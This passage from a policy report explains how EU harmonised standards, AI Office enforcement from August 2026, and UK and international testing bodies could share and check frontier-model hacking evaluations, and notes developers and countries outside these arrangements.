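Signing the Code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Following a harmonised standard would give it more protection. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write such a standard. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A developer that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that it has met the legal duties the standard covers.

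If a harmonised standard required 20 attempts per task in hacking tests, with safeguards off, a developer that did this would not have to explain why 20 was enough. The Commission could still challenge the developer, but would need evidence that it had departed from the standard or that following the standard had not met the law's requirements. The presumption would not apply to the developer's biology tests if the standard covered only hacking.

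This is the most direct way for an industry method to gain legal weight in Europe, because company engineers can sit on the committees that write the standards. But the process is slow. CEN and CENELEC began with standards for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring staff, and missed their original 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for those systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Until a suitable standard exists for general-purpose models, developers can rely on the Code or show in some other way that they comply.

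### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require measures to reduce risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare, the office can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code.

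The office plans to begin with technical discussions with developers rather than fines. The European Commission describes these discussions as its "first tool of choice", and expected to continue or intensify the ones already under way. They may get problems fixed faster than a legal case would, but outsiders learn little from them because they are private. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

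The table compares how the British institute, the EU and the network work.

| | UK | EU | International network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of authority | Voluntary agreements with developers | The AI Act | Cooperation between members |
| Access to models | The developer decides | The AI Office can require it | Each member relies on its own access |
| Public reporting | The institute publishes selected results | The AI Office gets the full report; signatories publish summaries where needed to manage the risk | Guidance and reports on joint exercises |
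| Consequence of a bad result | The developer decides what to do | The AI Office can require changes, restrict the model or impose a fine | None for the developer |

The EU has far more formal power than the British institute, but the institute has published more detailed results on frontier models. The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. It applies much less clearly to models that a company uses only for its own research, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved unreleased models.

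### Using the same evidence for several governments

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in the US, the UK and the EU. It has run 200 hacking tasks, with 20 attempts at each, first with safeguards off and then with them on. It has kept the logs, a list of tools, the result of every attempt, and notes on how it refined its prompts. It could send much the same package to all three governments.

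| Recipient | What the package could cover | What would still need separate work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | The hacking part of the model report | The other three named risks, outside evaluation unless an exception applies, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| UK AI Security Institute | A starting point for choosing its own tests | Tests on the institute's private networks |
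| US agencies | Evidence for CAISI under a voluntary agreement | The classified hacking benchmark, if the developer takes part |

Governments could check the package without repeating all of it. Suppose the British institute reruns 30 of the tasks. The model solved 12 of them in the developer's run, but solves the same 12 and 9 more in the institute's. If each run were equally likely to do better on any task where they differed, all nine differences would favour the same run only about once in 256 tries (2 × 0.5⁹). The institute should then look for a difference in prompts, hosting or computing budget before anyone uses the developer's score. If the two runs mostly agree, the EU could give more weight to the developer's other 170 results.

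A common format would let the developer describe a test once instead of three times. The governments might still make different decisions, because they may accept different levels of risk or because the developer may release the model with stricter filters in one place than in another. If the filters differ, the same tests of the model without safeguards could be used everywhere, but each version would need its own safeguard tests.

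Sharing also depends on politics, as the September dispute showed. Bilateral agreements may make sharing easier. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to explore coordinated evaluations and to work together on technical standards. Earlier that year, the British institute made similar agreements with Australia and Germany on evaluation practice and research.

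### Who stands outside

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code. The AI Act still applies to Meta, so it has to show by other means that it complies. India, which hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, is not one of the network's ten members, and neither is China.

METR's December 2025 list of 12 companies that had published a frontier safety policy includes no Chinese developers. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework. Chinese institutions have done some comparable work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

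The British institute found in 2026 that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this size, anyone could download a model with the same hacking ability about half a year after a developer releases a closed model with safeguards. A testing standard that only American and European companies follow would do little to prevent this.

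China does take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, so formal standards are one way to develop common methods. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compared three ways for institutes to contribute: through the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety, through a group that also includes China, or through a process open to every country. The first group would probably agree soonest, but the second would cover far more of the strongest models.

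Governments that don't trust one another could start by sharing methods that reveal no secrets, such as how to report uncertainty or isolate a model during a hacking test. Sharing test questions about weapons would be much harder. Another opportunity may come in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, which includes both China and the US. The British parliamentary committee has asked for evidence on how the country could use its presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.
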